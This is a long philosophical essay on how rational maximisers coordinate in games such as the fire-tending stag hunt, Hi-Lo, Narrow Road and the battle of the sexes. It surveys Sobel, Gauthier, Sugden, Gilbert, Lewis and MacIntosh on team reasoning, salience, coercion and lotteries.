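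Causal maximisers can cooperate when one player's choice affects the other's. If Column could see Row's move and was sure to match it, Row would cooperate, because cooperating would have a causal expected value of 2 and defecting 1. But that would be a different game, because in the prisoner's dilemma neither player can respond to what the other does.

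## Tending the fire: a better and a worse way to coordinate

Two people can want the same outcome, know that neither would gain by spoiling it, and still have no reason to do their part in it. Sobel gave such a case in 1975, to add another kind of trouble for maximisers to the kind that Gauthier had discussed. Two people would both do best if both tended a fire. The payoffs here are illustrative, not Sobel's own. Someone who tends alone gets 0, while idling is worth 2 whatever the other does:

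| | Column tends | Column idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Row tends** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row idles** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If p is Row's probability that Column will tend, tending has a causal expected value of 3p and idling has 2, so she tends if p is above 2/3. Neither act is dominant, so she needs a view about Column before she can choose. Both tending is an equilibrium, and so is both idling. In a third equilibrium, each tends with probability 2/3 and gets 2 on average, the same as they would get by idling.

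Game theorists call this structure the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call an outcome payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other outcome does. Tending the fire together is payoff-dominant, unlike mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gets more by defecting alone.

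### Looking for a first reason to tend

Row and Column both know that they would do best by tending together. But, as with Whiff and Poof's buttons, common knowledge of rationality is not enough for either to know what to expect. Row will tend only if she thinks Column is more than 2/3 likely to tend, and he will tend only if he thinks the same of her. Each of these beliefs depends on a further belief about what the other expects, and an equally consistent chain of beliefs would lead them both to idle.

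Colman (2003) makes the point in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* with Hi-Lo, which has the same structure as the button game. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 6 each if both choose High, 3 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Again, neither has a reason to choose High without a reason to expect the other to choose it. Colman writes that "one feels like pinching oneself" on first seeing the force of this.

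A player can't justify choosing High without thinking about the other player, even though High has the better best case and no worse a worst case. Colman shows this by changing one number. Suppose that Column gets 7 if he chooses Low while Row chooses High. Low is now dominant for Column, and Row, who can see this, should choose Low as well. But her own payoffs haven't changed, so if she compared only her best and worst cases, she would still choose High and get nothing.

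Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, contrasts a player who knows only that her opponent is perfectly rational with a meteorologist who must say how likely it is to rain in Norwich in ten days. Meteorologists may disagree, but each can explain how she got her answer from climate records, current air pressures and a theory of the weather. The player has nothing comparable to work from. Some game theorists call a strategy "rationalisable" if an endless chain of consistent beliefs supports it, and leave the player to settle on one chain. Both tending and idling are rationalisable. Sugden objects that the chain cannot explain how she came to hold the beliefs in it. He concludes that for some games common knowledge of rationality is an incoherent assumption, because it requires players to have probabilities that they have no means of forming.

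That conclusion seems too strong for the fire game. Two hyperrational players could, without contradiction, correctly expect each other to tend the fire, and therefore tend it. But nothing in their rationality or their knowledge of the game explains why they would expect this rather than the opposite.

### Gauthier's condition

In 1974 Gauthier proposed that if a game has several equilibria, ideally informed maximisers cannot settle on one that is worse for all of them than another. This condition would rule out mutual idling. Gauthier also held that maximisers could resolve every two-player game. Sobel rejected both claims. He pointed out that the only support for the condition was the argument that the players' decisions will run parallel, and he had already found that argument inadequate.

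As Sobel had objected, that argument would also lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which Gauthier did not accept. But Gauthier did use the condition to resolve a game in which weakly dominant strategies lead elsewhere. We can make such a game by lowering the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 2 in the previous section's dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
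| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is now only weakly dominant, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. Gauthier's condition rules out the players settling on defection. But if the payoff for defecting alone rises from 2 to 2.01, mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium, the condition no longer applies, and both players defect. The parallel argument compares only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing, so it is hard to see why it should work at 2 and fail at 2.01.

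Gauthier could reply that his argument assumes both would do best by performing a certain act together. This is true of the fire and of the table above, but not of a real dilemma, where each would do best by defecting alone. I think restricting the argument to cases where the assumption holds would answer the charge of inconsistency but not Sobel's main objection, because Row's tending does not influence Column even where both would do best by tending.

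What Gold and Colman call strong Stackelberg reasoning also reaches the better equilibrium, and it avoids the prisoner's dilemma problem. A player chooses as though the other could anticipate her choice and would respond in the way that is best for himself. If Row tends, Column's best response is to tend, and she gets 3. If she idles, his best response is to idle, and she gets 2, so she tends. In the dilemma, Column's best response to cooperation is to defect, so the same reasoning leads Row to defect. Gold and Colman present this reasoning as a heuristic, and the player need not believe that anyone can anticipate her. But a causal maximiser acts on her actual probabilities. If Row thinks Column is only 50 per cent likely to tend, she can't justify tending by imagining that he would anticipate it.

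Gauthier also applied the condition to a three-person game with only one equilibrium, and concluded that maximisers could not resolve it. Adding a thief to the fire game shows how a rule about several equilibria could matter in such a game. If the thief stays at home, he gets 1, and Row and Column play the fire game as before. If he comes, he gets 3 if both have tended and 0 otherwise, and anyone who tends gets nothing. The only equilibrium is for Row and Column to idle while the thief stays at home, because he would come if they both tended. But if we hold the thief's choice fixed, Row and Column are in the worse equilibrium of the original fire game, so applying the condition to their two-person game rules out the only equilibrium of the three-person game. Sobel was unsure about Gauthier's own example, but thought that maximisers might resolve it at its sole equilibrium after all.

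Gauthier's *Coordination* (1975) is more careful about this. It proposes a principle of coordination, under which each player does her part in the best equilibrium if exactly one is best, and rules out applying it to reduced games. The principle is consistent with maximising, because a player who expects the other to follow it does best by following it too. But the same is true of a principle of doing one's part in the safest equilibrium, under which both players would idle. As with Sugden's authoritative books, this consistency gives neither principle any authority.

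The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later added a similar principle to their own theory as an extra axiom. According to Gold and Colman, they regarded it as a temporary workaround, and Harsanyi eventually gave it up because of an argument by Robert Aumann. Aumann argued that agreeing to aim for the payoff-dominant outcome may not help, even though neither player would gain by breaking the agreement if the other kept it. In his stag hunt, two stag hunters get 9 each, two hare hunters get 7 each, and if they split up the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter 0. Each player wants the other to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, since this raises her payoff from 0 to 9 if she hunts stag and from 7 to 8 if she hunts hare. Someone who planned to hunt hare would therefore still promise to hunt stag, so the promise conveys no information about what she will do. In the fire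 game, an idler gets 2 whatever Column does, so she has no motive to lure Column to the fire, and Aumann's argument does not show that her promise would be uninformative.

### Equal probabilities

Players with no grounds for predicting each other might use the principle of insufficient reason and treat each of the other's options as equally likely. In a game that Sugden calls Red and White, two people in separate rooms each press a red or a white key. Each wins £10 if both press red, £100 if both press white, and nothing if they press different colours. With equal probabilities, pressing white has an expected value of £50 and pressing red £5, so both press white.

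In the fire game, equal probabilities make tending worth 1.5 and idling worth 2, so both players idle and get 2 each when they could have had 3. The principle works well in Red and White because a player should press white as long as she thinks the other is more than 1/11 likely to. In the fire game, she should tend only if she thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to. The principle leads players to the equilibrium that Harsanyi and Selten called risk-dominant, which in a symmetrical game like either of these is the one whose act does better against even odds. Both pressing white is risk-dominant and also payoff-dominant, but in the fire game both idling is risk-dominant and both tending is payoff-dominant.

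Colman argues that assigning equal probabilities to the other player's acts cannot justify even the good result in a game like Hi-Lo. As with Whiff and Poof, each player can follow the other's calculation, so neither can keep treating the other's acts as equally likely.

This shows that hyperrational players cannot end up with equal probabilities, but they might still start with them and revise them. In Red and White, revising would take them from even odds to certainty that both will press white, and in the fire game to certainty that both will idle. Game theorists have proposed procedures of this kind, but Sugden objects that nobody has shown that a rational player must follow any particular one. He also objects that the procedures require the players to start from the same probabilities and to know that they do, without explaining how this comes about.

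If Column's acts are given equal probabilities, the probability that he tends the fire also depends on how one counts the acts. If he can idle by sleeping or by singing, he has three acts, and tending gets a probability of 1/3. If he can tend the fire in three different ways and idle in only one, tending gets 3/4 and Row should tend. It would be odd if the players' prospects depended on how their acts were counted. Sobel's own narrower use of the principle, for players known to be indifferent, would not apply to the fire game.

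Gold and Colman report that virtually all players choose High in experiments on Hi-Lo. Colman had described tests of payoff dominance in general as giving mixed results, which would be unsurprising if some of the games involved a risk like that of tending alone. One explanation of the success in Hi-Lo is that players use very simple reasoning. In "level-k" theories, a level-1 player assumes that the other chooses at random, a level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1, and so on. Experimenters have found level 1 to be the most common, followed by level 2. Players at both levels would choose High in Hi-Lo but idle in the fire game. So people's success in Hi-Lo is poor evidence that they aim at payoff-dominant outcomes as such.

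### Team reasoning

The main alternative starts by treating teams as agents. Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency*, observe that decision theorists almost always treat only individuals as agents, however altruistic their preferences. A few writers, beginning with Hodgson in 1967, have allowed teams to be agents as well. Row then asks what she and Column should do, rather than what she should do given what Column will do. The best pair of acts is for both to tend the fire, so she does her part.

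Team reasoning is different from caring about the other player. Suppose that Row and Column each value an outcome by the average of their two payoffs. Tending together is then worth 3 to each, idling together is worth 2, and having only one of them tend is worth 1. Row should now tend if she thinks Column is more than 1/3 likely to tend, instead of more than 2/3, but both equilibria remain and she still has no basis for predicting what Column will do. In Hi-Lo, where the players' payoffs are always equal, Gold and Colman show that giving weight to the other's payoff changes nothing.

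Sugden explains the difference by asking who a book of advice is for. A chess book advises one player on playing against another, while a bridge book advises a partnership, and its author can assume that both partners will follow it. For partners who play Red and White, the right advice is obviously to press the white keys. Asking why either partner, as an individual, should follow that advice restarts the regress. Sugden suggests that it may be a mistake to think this question needs an answer.

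Team reasoners can still be uncertain whether others are reasoning as a team. In the economist Michael Bacharach's version of team reasoning, a psychological process leads each person to think as "we" with some probability. A team reasoner takes that probability into account and does what is best for the team on average, even if she does worse herself. Suppose the team's payoff is the sum of the players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 3 if only one player cooperates and 2 if both defect, so a team reasoner cooperates even if she is certain that the other will defect and leave her with 0. In the fire game, she would not tend if she were certain that Column would idle, because tending would reduce the total from 4 to 2.

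Sugden's team reasoners are more careful. They do their part only if they are assured that the others will too, and only if everyone benefits. Gold and Colman report that in his later work Sugden measures the benefit against what each player could guarantee herself alone, and no longer requires the result to be the best available. Both pressing red then becomes an acceptable solution to Red and White, since neither player can guarantee herself £10. Both idling in the fire game does not qualify, because each player can guarantee herself 2.

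Critics question whether it is rational to think as a member of a team. The philosopher Susan Hurley held that a theory of rational choice should determine which unit ought to act, and argued that an individual can see that a group would achieve results she prefers. Bacharach and Sugden deny that instrumental rationality can settle this, because one has to know whose goals are in question before asking how best to achieve them. Gold and Colman largely agree, and expect that any good argument for identifying with a group would have to be moral. If they are right, team reasoning can explain how people who already think as a team reach the better equilibrium, but it gives an individual causal maximiser no reason to join them.

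Sugden acknowledges that team reasoning also leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and Sobel had complained that Gauthier's argument does the same. This was a problem for Gauthier in 1974, but team theorists can accept it because they don't claim that each player is maximising individually. Tending the fire still differs from cooperating in the dilemma. If Row and Column know each other to be team reasoners, tending also has the greatest causal expected value for each of them, whereas cooperating in the dilemma does not.

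Regan's solution to the problem of Whiff and Poof, which he called cooperative utilitarianism, belongs to this family. Each agent is ready to do his part in the best pattern of behaviour for the group of agents who are also ready. Sobel, in his 1985 review, thought that this theory and act-utilitarianism permit the same acts for any one agent in any given situation. Suppose that Row and Column want the largest total payoff. By either theory, Row should idle if Column is going to idle and tend if he is going to tend. The theories differ only when we consider the two players together. Both can idle and satisfy act-utilitarianism, but two people who were ready to cooperate would have tended. Sobel suggested that a utilitarian God might therefore prefer Regan's theory as a law for His subjects, even though it does not change what any one of them should do in a given situation.

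### The need for coercion

Such a law would have to get its subjects to expect the right things of one another. Penalties are more direct. In "The Need for Coercion", Sobel tried to show only that even hyperrational act-utilitarians could need coercion, not that they are morally perfect.

The prisoner's dilemma could not support that claim, because two act-utilitarians who faced it would both cooperate. The fire game can. With the payoffs added together, the outcome is worth 6 if both tend, 4 if neither does and 2 if only one does:

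| | Column tends | Column idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Row tends** | 6 | 2 |
| **Row idles** | 2 | 4 |

Row should tend the fire if she thinks Column is more than 1/3 likely to tend it. Even odds would be enough, but hyperrational players are no more justified in assuming even odds here than in Hi-Lo. If each correctly expects the other to idle, both idle, and neither has made a mistake or acted selfishly.

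Suppose that anyone who idles suffers a penalty worth 3. If Column idles and Row tends, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, because Column suffers the penalty. If both idle, it is 4 − 6 = −2. So tending is now better for Row even if Column idles, and it was already better if he tends. Any penalty above 2 makes tending strictly dominant, so both players tend and nobody suffers the penalty. Coercion removes the need to predict the other player, so it succeeds where knowing the best outcome failed.

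A penalty deters act-utilitarians only if it reduces total welfare. They would ignore a fine that passed from the idler to someone who valued the money equally, because the total would be unchanged. Threatening one of them is enough. If only Column faces the penalty, tending is dominant for him. Row knows this, so she expects him to tend and willingly joins him, even though her own payoffs haven't changed.

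This also limits the argument, since anything else that gave Row the same expectation would work as well. Correct guesses would be enough, and so would a known habit of team reasoning. Sobel argues that perfect utilitarians could need coercion, not that they always would or that nothing else could help them. But those other remedies work only if each player has grounds for relying on them, while a large enough penalty works even without such grounds.

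The penalty works only if the players believe it will be imposed, which is harder to believe if the enforcer is also a hyperrational act-utilitarian. Once somebody has idled, punishing him only makes things worse, unless it affects what people do later. In a game played once, such an enforcer would not punish him, and the players would know it. They would need an automatic device or an enforcer with different motives, and if several of these would work equally well, they would first have to coordinate on one.

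## Choosing between equally good ways to coordinate

Players who could use any of several equally good enforcers cannot settle the matter by looking for the best one. The simplest game of this kind is one that Sugden calls Narrow Road. Two drivers approach each other, and each must steer to her own left or her own right. They pass safely if they choose the same side and collide if they don't:

| | Column steers left | Column steers right |
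|---|---|---|
| **Row steers left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Row steers right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

If p is Row's probability that Column will steer left, steering left has an expected value of 10p for her and steering right has an expected value of 10(1 − p). She therefore steers left if p is above 1/2. The game has three equilibria: both drivers steer left, both steer right, or each tosses a fair coin and they collide half the time.

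The ideas that helped somewhat with the fire don't help here. Gauthier's principle of coordination applies only if one equilibrium is best. If Row assigns equal probability to Column's two acts, each of Row's own acts has an expected utility of 5, so the principle of insufficient reason doesn't favour either. Two team reasoners who ask what they should do together find two equally good answers.

Real drivers who could talk beforehand would agree on a side. Sugden allows Row and Column to do this too, but their agreement is not binding.

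### What an agreement adds

Suppose the two drivers agree to steer left. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement if the other keeps it. But if Hodgson was right about promise-keeping among act-utilitarians, they have no reason to keep it either. Sugden points out that this holds even if each driver cares only about herself, since both want the same outcome.

Neither Row nor Column values keeping promises for its own sake, so the agreement matters to Row only if it has made Column more likely to steer left. It has done that only if it has made him expect her to steer left, and he would expect that only if he thought it had made her expect him to steer left. This returns Row to the question of whether the agreement has made Column more likely to steer left. As *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* restates the argument, an act of this kind has the greatest utility only if the other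 person expects it, and the other person expects it only if it has the greatest utility. So neither can be established without first establishing the other.

This leaves the drivers no better off than if they had never spoken. It doesn't give them a reason to break the agreement, because the same regress would defeat any reason for steering right.

Row and Column would be better off if one of them were less of a maximiser. Suppose Row thinks that having promised to do something is a reason to do it, and Column knows this about her. Row steers left because she promised to, and Column, who may be a perfect maximiser, steers left because he knows she will. Hodgson argued, in a passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, that acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably have worse consequences than acting on more specific moral rules, even if nobody misapplied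 the principle. Hayward (2023) similarly argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that what anyone can achieve depends partly on what other moral agents think they ought to do, so agents who look at their options differently from act-utilitarians can have better outcomes available to them.

### Lewis's reply to Hodgson

David Lewis answered Hodgson in a short 1972 paper, "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness". In his example, two people in separate rooms each have a red button and a green one, and the results are good only if they press the same colour. One of them sends the other a message that she has pressed red. Hodgson's argument implies that the other has no reason to believe her. Lewis replied that Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from what he put into the description of the case. Their rationality and utilitarianism are consistent with truthfulness but do not entail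 it. If they also expect truthfulness from each other, as people ordinarily do, each has a good utilitarian reason to be truthful.

Let q be Row's probability that Column will steer as the two drivers agreed. Keeping the agreement is worth 10q to her and doing the opposite is worth 10(1 − q), so she keeps it if q is above 1/2. Lewis is right that Hodgson's description allows a high value of q, but it also allows a low one. If each driver expected the other to do the opposite of what they had agreed, both would steer right and get 10, and neither would have made a mistake. By agreeing, they have replaced a choice between left and right with a choice between keeping the agreement and doing the opposite, with the same payoffs.

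So Lewis's reply assumes an expectation without giving a reason for it. Piper makes this objection to both Lewis and Gibbard in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. They allow precedents to guide the players, but a precedent requires people to have already behaved in some regular way, and the principle of utility could not have produced that regularity. Piper argues that a real refutation of Hodgson would have to show that practices like truth-telling could arise "by Utilitarian reasoning alone". Piper also considers John Rawls's suggestion that the utilitarians might remember some useful rules of thumb from an earlier, less ideal society. Such memories could well break the tie, but they would come from a history that the utilitarians' reasoning did not produce.

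Lewis does not have to meet Piper's standard if he only wants to show that act-utilitarians can communicate, provided they have something like a shared history. His summary of *Convention* in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis* gives the example of drivers who keep to the right to coordinate with one another, although they would all have been just as well off driving on the left. Hodgson was therefore wrong if he meant that truth-telling is impossible among well-informed act-utilitarians. But hyperrational players cannot derive a habit of truthfulness from what they know about the game and each other, and they cannot resolve Narrow Road even after a conversation.

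A more ambitious defence of agreements would change what counts as a reason. In *Rationality in collective action*, Gilbert argues that people can be jointly committed to intend something as a body, and that a suitable collective intention resolves coordination problems. Her claim is about agents who are rational in a broader sense than game theory's, so her account does not help causal maximisers as such.

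### Options that stand out

People often coordinate without any agreement. In a variant of Red and White that Sugden discusses, the keys are marked "heads" and "tails", and each player wins £100 if both choose the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling conjectured in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most people would choose heads, and an experiment with smaller prizes later confirmed this. An option is salient if it stands out from the others and everyone knows that it does. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome on which people's expectations converge in this way, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

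Schelling thought that using such clues was fully rational. As Sugden quotes him, some rule is necessary "if success is to exceed coincidence", so the best rule the players can find is a rational one. He also held that people who follow a theory of how to play must do at least as well as people without one. A theory based only on the payoffs in the heads-and-tails game would give players no reason to prefer either key, so they could do no better than choose at random. They would win half the time, while people without the theory would do better by choosing heads.

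That is good advice for somebody playing with ordinary people, who already tend to choose heads. In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert (1989) asks whether it would still be good advice if the players knew nothing about such tendencies. She imagines that a kidnapper has put two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells, each with four coloured buttons. If they press the same colour they go free, and otherwise they die. Shortly before they choose, both hear a radio report about a party at which everything will be red. Red now stands out for both of them, and each knows this.

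Sally knows that she should press red if Joe will. To predict whether he will, she tries to reproduce his reasoning, but he is trying to predict whether she will press red. Neither of them can settle this from the fact that red is salient. Calculating expected values does not help, because Sally still needs a reason to think Joe is more likely to press red than any other colour.

Gilbert varies the story to show that an option can be salient without giving anyone a reason to choose it. In the new version, the radio reports that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it at any cost. Red now stands out more than ever because neither of them will press it. It is hard to believe that its salience gives them even a weak reason to press it.

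The philosopher Jane Heal argued that the players have a reason to choose the salient option, because it is their only, or at least their most reliable, way to coordinate. Gilbert replies that they would coordinate just as well if both pressed yellow. Pressing red is more reliable only if people tend to press it, and Heal said that the players don't need to appeal to such a tendency.

In his 1975 paper on coordination, Gauthier agreed that salience does not itself give a maximiser a reason, but suggested that the players could redescribe their options. Suppose a road sign makes left salient in Narrow Road. Each driver could see her choice as one between seeking the salient side and ignoring salience, which means picking a side at random. They get 10 each if both seek the salient side, and 5 each on average if either ignores salience. The redescribed game has one best equilibrium, so by Gauthier's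 principle both should steer left. Gilbert objects that each driver has a reason to redescribe the game this way only if she expects the other to do so. The new description also leaves out the option of deliberately steering right. If we put that option back, both steering right is again as good as both steering left.

### The advantage of being slightly irrational

A driver who believes that others are drawn to salient options does have a reason to choose them. Lewis had suggested that people tend to pick the salient option as a last resort, when they have no stronger ground for choice. Suppose Row thinks there is a probability e that Column will follow the road sign without thinking, and that otherwise he is equally likely to go either way. Her probability that he will steer left is then

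e + (1 − e)/2 = (1 + e)/2,

which is above one half however small e is. If e is 2 per cent, steering left is worth 5.1 and steering right 4.9. She steers left for certain. If Column has the same suspicion about her, so does he, and they get 10 each.

But this calculation assumes even odds for what a thoughtful Column would do, and hyperrational players are no more entitled to assume that here than in the fire game. If a thoughtful Column would steer right, a 2 per cent chance of a thoughtless one is not enough to make Row steer left. The chance of a thoughtless Column, e, must be above one half for steering left to be better for Row whatever a thoughtful Column would do. A smaller suspicion helps players who would otherwise be evenly balanced, but it does not remove the other equilibrium.

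Gilbert notes that this could work without anyone being irrational, as long as each player believed that the others had the tendency. She finds this disturbing, because each player would be wrong about the others and would think that she alone was acting for reasons. Gilbert thinks it more likely that people feel the pull of the salient option themselves, and see no reason to resist it once they suppose that others feel it too. They may then mistake the pull for a reason, much as, on Hume's account, we mistake our habit of expecting one event to follow another for a necessary connection between them.

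Sugden accepts Gilbert's logic and concludes that rational players coordinate through salience only because it is not common knowledge that they are perfectly rational. Yet he shares Heal's feeling that choosing the salient option is obviously rational, and takes this as a reason to look beyond the standard conception of rationality. He advises the players, as a team, to choose the salient combination if there is one. This is good advice for Sally and Joe, because they are certain to match if both follow it, but would match only a third of the time if both avoided red and picked at random from the other three colours. With two options it is less clear that the advice is the best available, since the drivers would coordinate equally well if both avoided the salient option.

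### The stretched dilemma

If the players have no clue, they can try to make one by tossing a coin. Sobel and MacIntosh disagreed about how far this would help Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who cooperate with one another even when defecting would pay. Sobel argued that the best rule for two people to follow may not tell either of them what to do on a given occasion. They might then need a state to give them orders. His example is a prisoner's dilemma with one very large payoff:

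| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 100 |
| **Row defects** | 100, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting is strictly dominant, as in any prisoner's dilemma. But mutual cooperation is now a poor compromise, because it yields a total of 6, compared with 101 if exactly one player defects. If a shared lottery decides who defects, each player has an even chance of getting 100 or 1, for an expected payoff of 50.5. Without a lottery, the plan "one of us defects" does not specify which one. Sobel concluded that even constrained maximisers would then both defect and get 2 each.

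MacIntosh replies that the benefits of cooperating are also a reason to hold a lottery. Constrained maximisers would abide by the result, so they would not need a state to enforce it. If they had no shared lottery, they could agree that each would toss his own coin and defect on heads. The four outcomes are then equally likely, and each player expects (100 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 26.5. The best biased coins would raise this only to about 26.503. If they had no coins, they could both cooperate and get 3, which is still more than 2.

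One might object that Gauthier's agents accept only a fair share of the gains, and that 3 is far below the 50.5 each could claim. MacIntosh answers that what someone can fairly claim depends on what is possible. If a machine could give us everything we wanted, we might each claim all of it, but without the machine nobody is unreasonable to accept less. This seems right, and it answers Sobel's objection as long as the players can settle on one of the arrangements.

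Causal maximisers cannot use any of them. A player assigned to cooperate by the lottery gets 1 if he cooperates and 2 if he defects, so he defects. The player assigned to defect also defects. Both know this before they hold the lottery, so it does not change what they do.

### The movies or the library

A lottery can help causal maximisers if the result leaves neither of them with a reason to disobey. Suppose that Row and Column want to spend the evening together, but Row prefers the movies and Column the library:

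| | Column goes to the movies | Column goes to the library |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes to the movies** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row goes to the library** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The payoffs are those of MacIntosh's second case, which he simplified from Sobel. Game theorists call this structure the battle of the sexes. Like Narrow Road, it has two equilibria in which each player chooses a definite act, but the players disagree about which is better. In MacIntosh's story about the movies and the library, each friend would rather go alone to his favourite place than accompany the other, so that story is closer to the stretched dilemma.

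There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which Row goes to the movies with probability 3/5 and Column with probability 2/5, so that each is indifferent between the two places. They meet only 48 per cent of the time and get 1.2 each on average. Either would do better by giving in and meeting at the other's preferred place, which is worth 2. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, discusses a version with payoffs of 2 and 1, and remarks that there is not yet a good explanation of how players reach any one of the three equilibria. If the players end up in different places, it may be because each hoped to get her own way or each expected to have to give in.

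Deciding by a shared coin toss is worth 2.5 to each player. Once the coin has landed, each wants to follow it if the other will, even if that means going to the place she likes less, because going there together is worth 2 and going elsewhere alone is worth nothing. So the players will follow the coin without penalties and without being constrained maximisers. Strictly, Hodgson's problem remains, because the players would also meet if each expected the other to do the opposite of what the coin indicated. MacIntosh sets this problem aside by supposing that the players can commit themselves to the result.

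Separate coins help less than a shared one. If each player follows her own fair coin, they meet half the time and each expects 1.25. But a causal maximiser who knows that her friend is tossing a fair coin will ignore her own and go to her favourite place. Row, for example, expects 1.5 from going to the movies and only 1 from going to the library. If both players reason this way, they go to different places and get nothing. They would need to commit to following separate coins, which they don't need to do with a shared coin.

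MacIntosh points out that neither of them can settle the matter by setting off first, because if that were rational, both would do it, and each would race to a different place. Obstinacy works better, but only if one of them has it, since two equally obstinate people get nothing. If Column knows that Row is incapable of going anywhere but the movies, he goes to the movies and gets 2. Row gets her way, but Column still does better than he would under the mixed equilibrium.

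### Choosing a lottery or a sovereign

The shared coin solves the problem only if there is exactly one coin and one person to toss it. If Row and Column each have a coin, they must decide which to use and who will toss it. Both coins are fair and neither player minds which one they use, so they face the same problem as in Narrow Road. They could toss a coin to decide, but they would first have to choose a coin for that toss. MacIntosh considers some solutions. One player could volunteer, but both might, and then one would have to withdraw. They could use the first coin they find or the nearest one, but they might find two at once, or two might be equally near.

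A referee for MacIntosh's paper gave the example of two people who reach a narrow doorway together. Both say "After you", then both start through, then both stop and offer to go first. Neither is irrational, and they can talk as much as they like, but in principle they could go on like this for ever.

The political philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people could escape from conflict by submitting to a sovereign with the power to punish them. This does not by itself remove the need for a lottery. Suppose there are two possible sovereigns, one who would make everyone go to the movies and one who would make everyone go to the library. Row and Column want to submit to the same sovereign, but they disagree about which, just as they disagreed about where to go. They would both accept a sovereign who kept his policy secret or tossed a coin to decide it, because each could then expect 2.5. But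 if two such sovereigns are available, the friends have to choose between them, and neither is the better choice.

The philosopher Jean Hampton suggested several ways in which people might agree on a sovereign. For example, one person could hold out until the others gave in, or the most risk-averse could concede as a deadline approached. MacIntosh replies to each suggestion that it doesn't determine who should concede if the players are equally stubborn and equally averse to risk. A conqueror could end the deadlock by threatening anyone who refused to obey him, but MacIntosh says that this would replace the original problem with one in which only one choice is sensible, rather than solve it. The threat would change the payoffs, as the penalties in the fire game did. This is a good remedy for people who have a conqueror, but the players cannot count on being able to appoint one.

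This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks rational people could always reason their way to a government. It is less serious for Sobel, who claimed only that perfect agents could need coercion. If anything, it strengthens the case for existing coercion, since people who already have a sovereign do not have to choose one.

### Voting until they agree

In his regress, MacIntosh assumes that the players cannot break a tie, but he then considers players who can. If each has a fixed private procedure for choosing between equal options, the two procedures may happen to select the same lottery, but if they don't, repeating them will never help. Random procedures are better, because players who disagree at first may agree when they try again.

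Suppose that in each round the two players vote on a particular lottery, and each votes yes with probability 1/2. Both vote yes in one round out of four, so the chance that they have still not agreed after n rounds is (3/4)^n. The probability that they have agreed by round n is therefore

1 − (3/4)^n.

On average they need four rounds. Things go faster if there are two lotteries, each player names one, and a match on either counts. The chance of success is then 1/2 in each round:

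| Rounds | Both vote yes to a given lottery | Both name the same one of two lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 76.3% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 99.9999% |

The probability that the players coordinate never reaches 1 in a finite number of rounds. MacIntosh concludes that rationality cannot guarantee coordination and that whether the players succeed in time depends partly on luck.

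He is right about the guarantee, but a causal maximiser doesn't need one. She acts on expected values, and almost nothing she does is certain to succeed. Suppose Row and Column have time for ten rounds of voting and get nothing if they fail to agree. With the slower procedure, voting is worth about 0.944 × 2.5 = 2.36 to each. That is more than either would get by giving in straight away, and nearly twice the value of the mixed equilibrium. Luck would matter more if each round substantially reduced the payoffs or if time were short. The drivers in Narrow Road have only one round, and if each tosses a private coin, they will coordinate only half the time.

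It is harder to explain how the players came to be voting at all. The calculation assumes that they vote on the same lottery, that both will treat two yes votes as final, and that each votes yes half the time. They could have used many other procedures, so something must have led them both to this one. The random votes also need explaining. If there is only one lottery on the ballot and the players don't mind which lottery they use, voting yes is never worse than voting no and is better if the other votes yes, so they might as well both vote yes at once. Randomising makes more sense when each has to name one of two lotteries, but even then, as in matching pennies, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to name either has no reason to randomise.

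### Picking as a kind of rational choice

Such a player must still act, and in most decisions this causes no trouble. If two tins of soup are equally good and both are better than going hungry, it would be absurd to starve for lack of a reason to prefer one. MacIntosh says that someone who takes either tin rationally chooses it over hunger, and that taking one tin instead of the other is at worst non-rational, not irrational. He adds that nearly every action includes arbitrary details, such as the exact shape of the letters in a signature. He therefore calls a choice "preference rational" when the agent's preferences determine it, and "process rational" when some further process breaks a tie between options she likes equally. A causal maximiser can accept this, because any of the tied acts is maximising.

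It matters whether one person has to pick or two. With the soup, either tin is as good as the other. In Narrow Road, Row's acts may be tied given her evidence, but their actual results differ, because once Column has picked a side, one of her acts gets her 10 and the other gets her nothing. Both players can pick rationally and still collide. Picking gives each player an act without giving their reasoning a determinate result, so the game still fails to resolve in Sobel's sense.

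MacIntosh goes further, arguing that we would think a community crazy if its members left vital matters unsettled because they couldn't agree on which coin to toss. If rational communities must be able to settle such matters, then their rationality requires more than rational members. The members' ways of breaking ties must also fit together, and individual reasoning can't ensure that they do. On this view, a person might be strategically rational in one group and not in another. Evolution could have produced groups whose members fit together well, and MacIntosh thinks it would favour "the prejudiced and the picky", who are less likely to face a tie.

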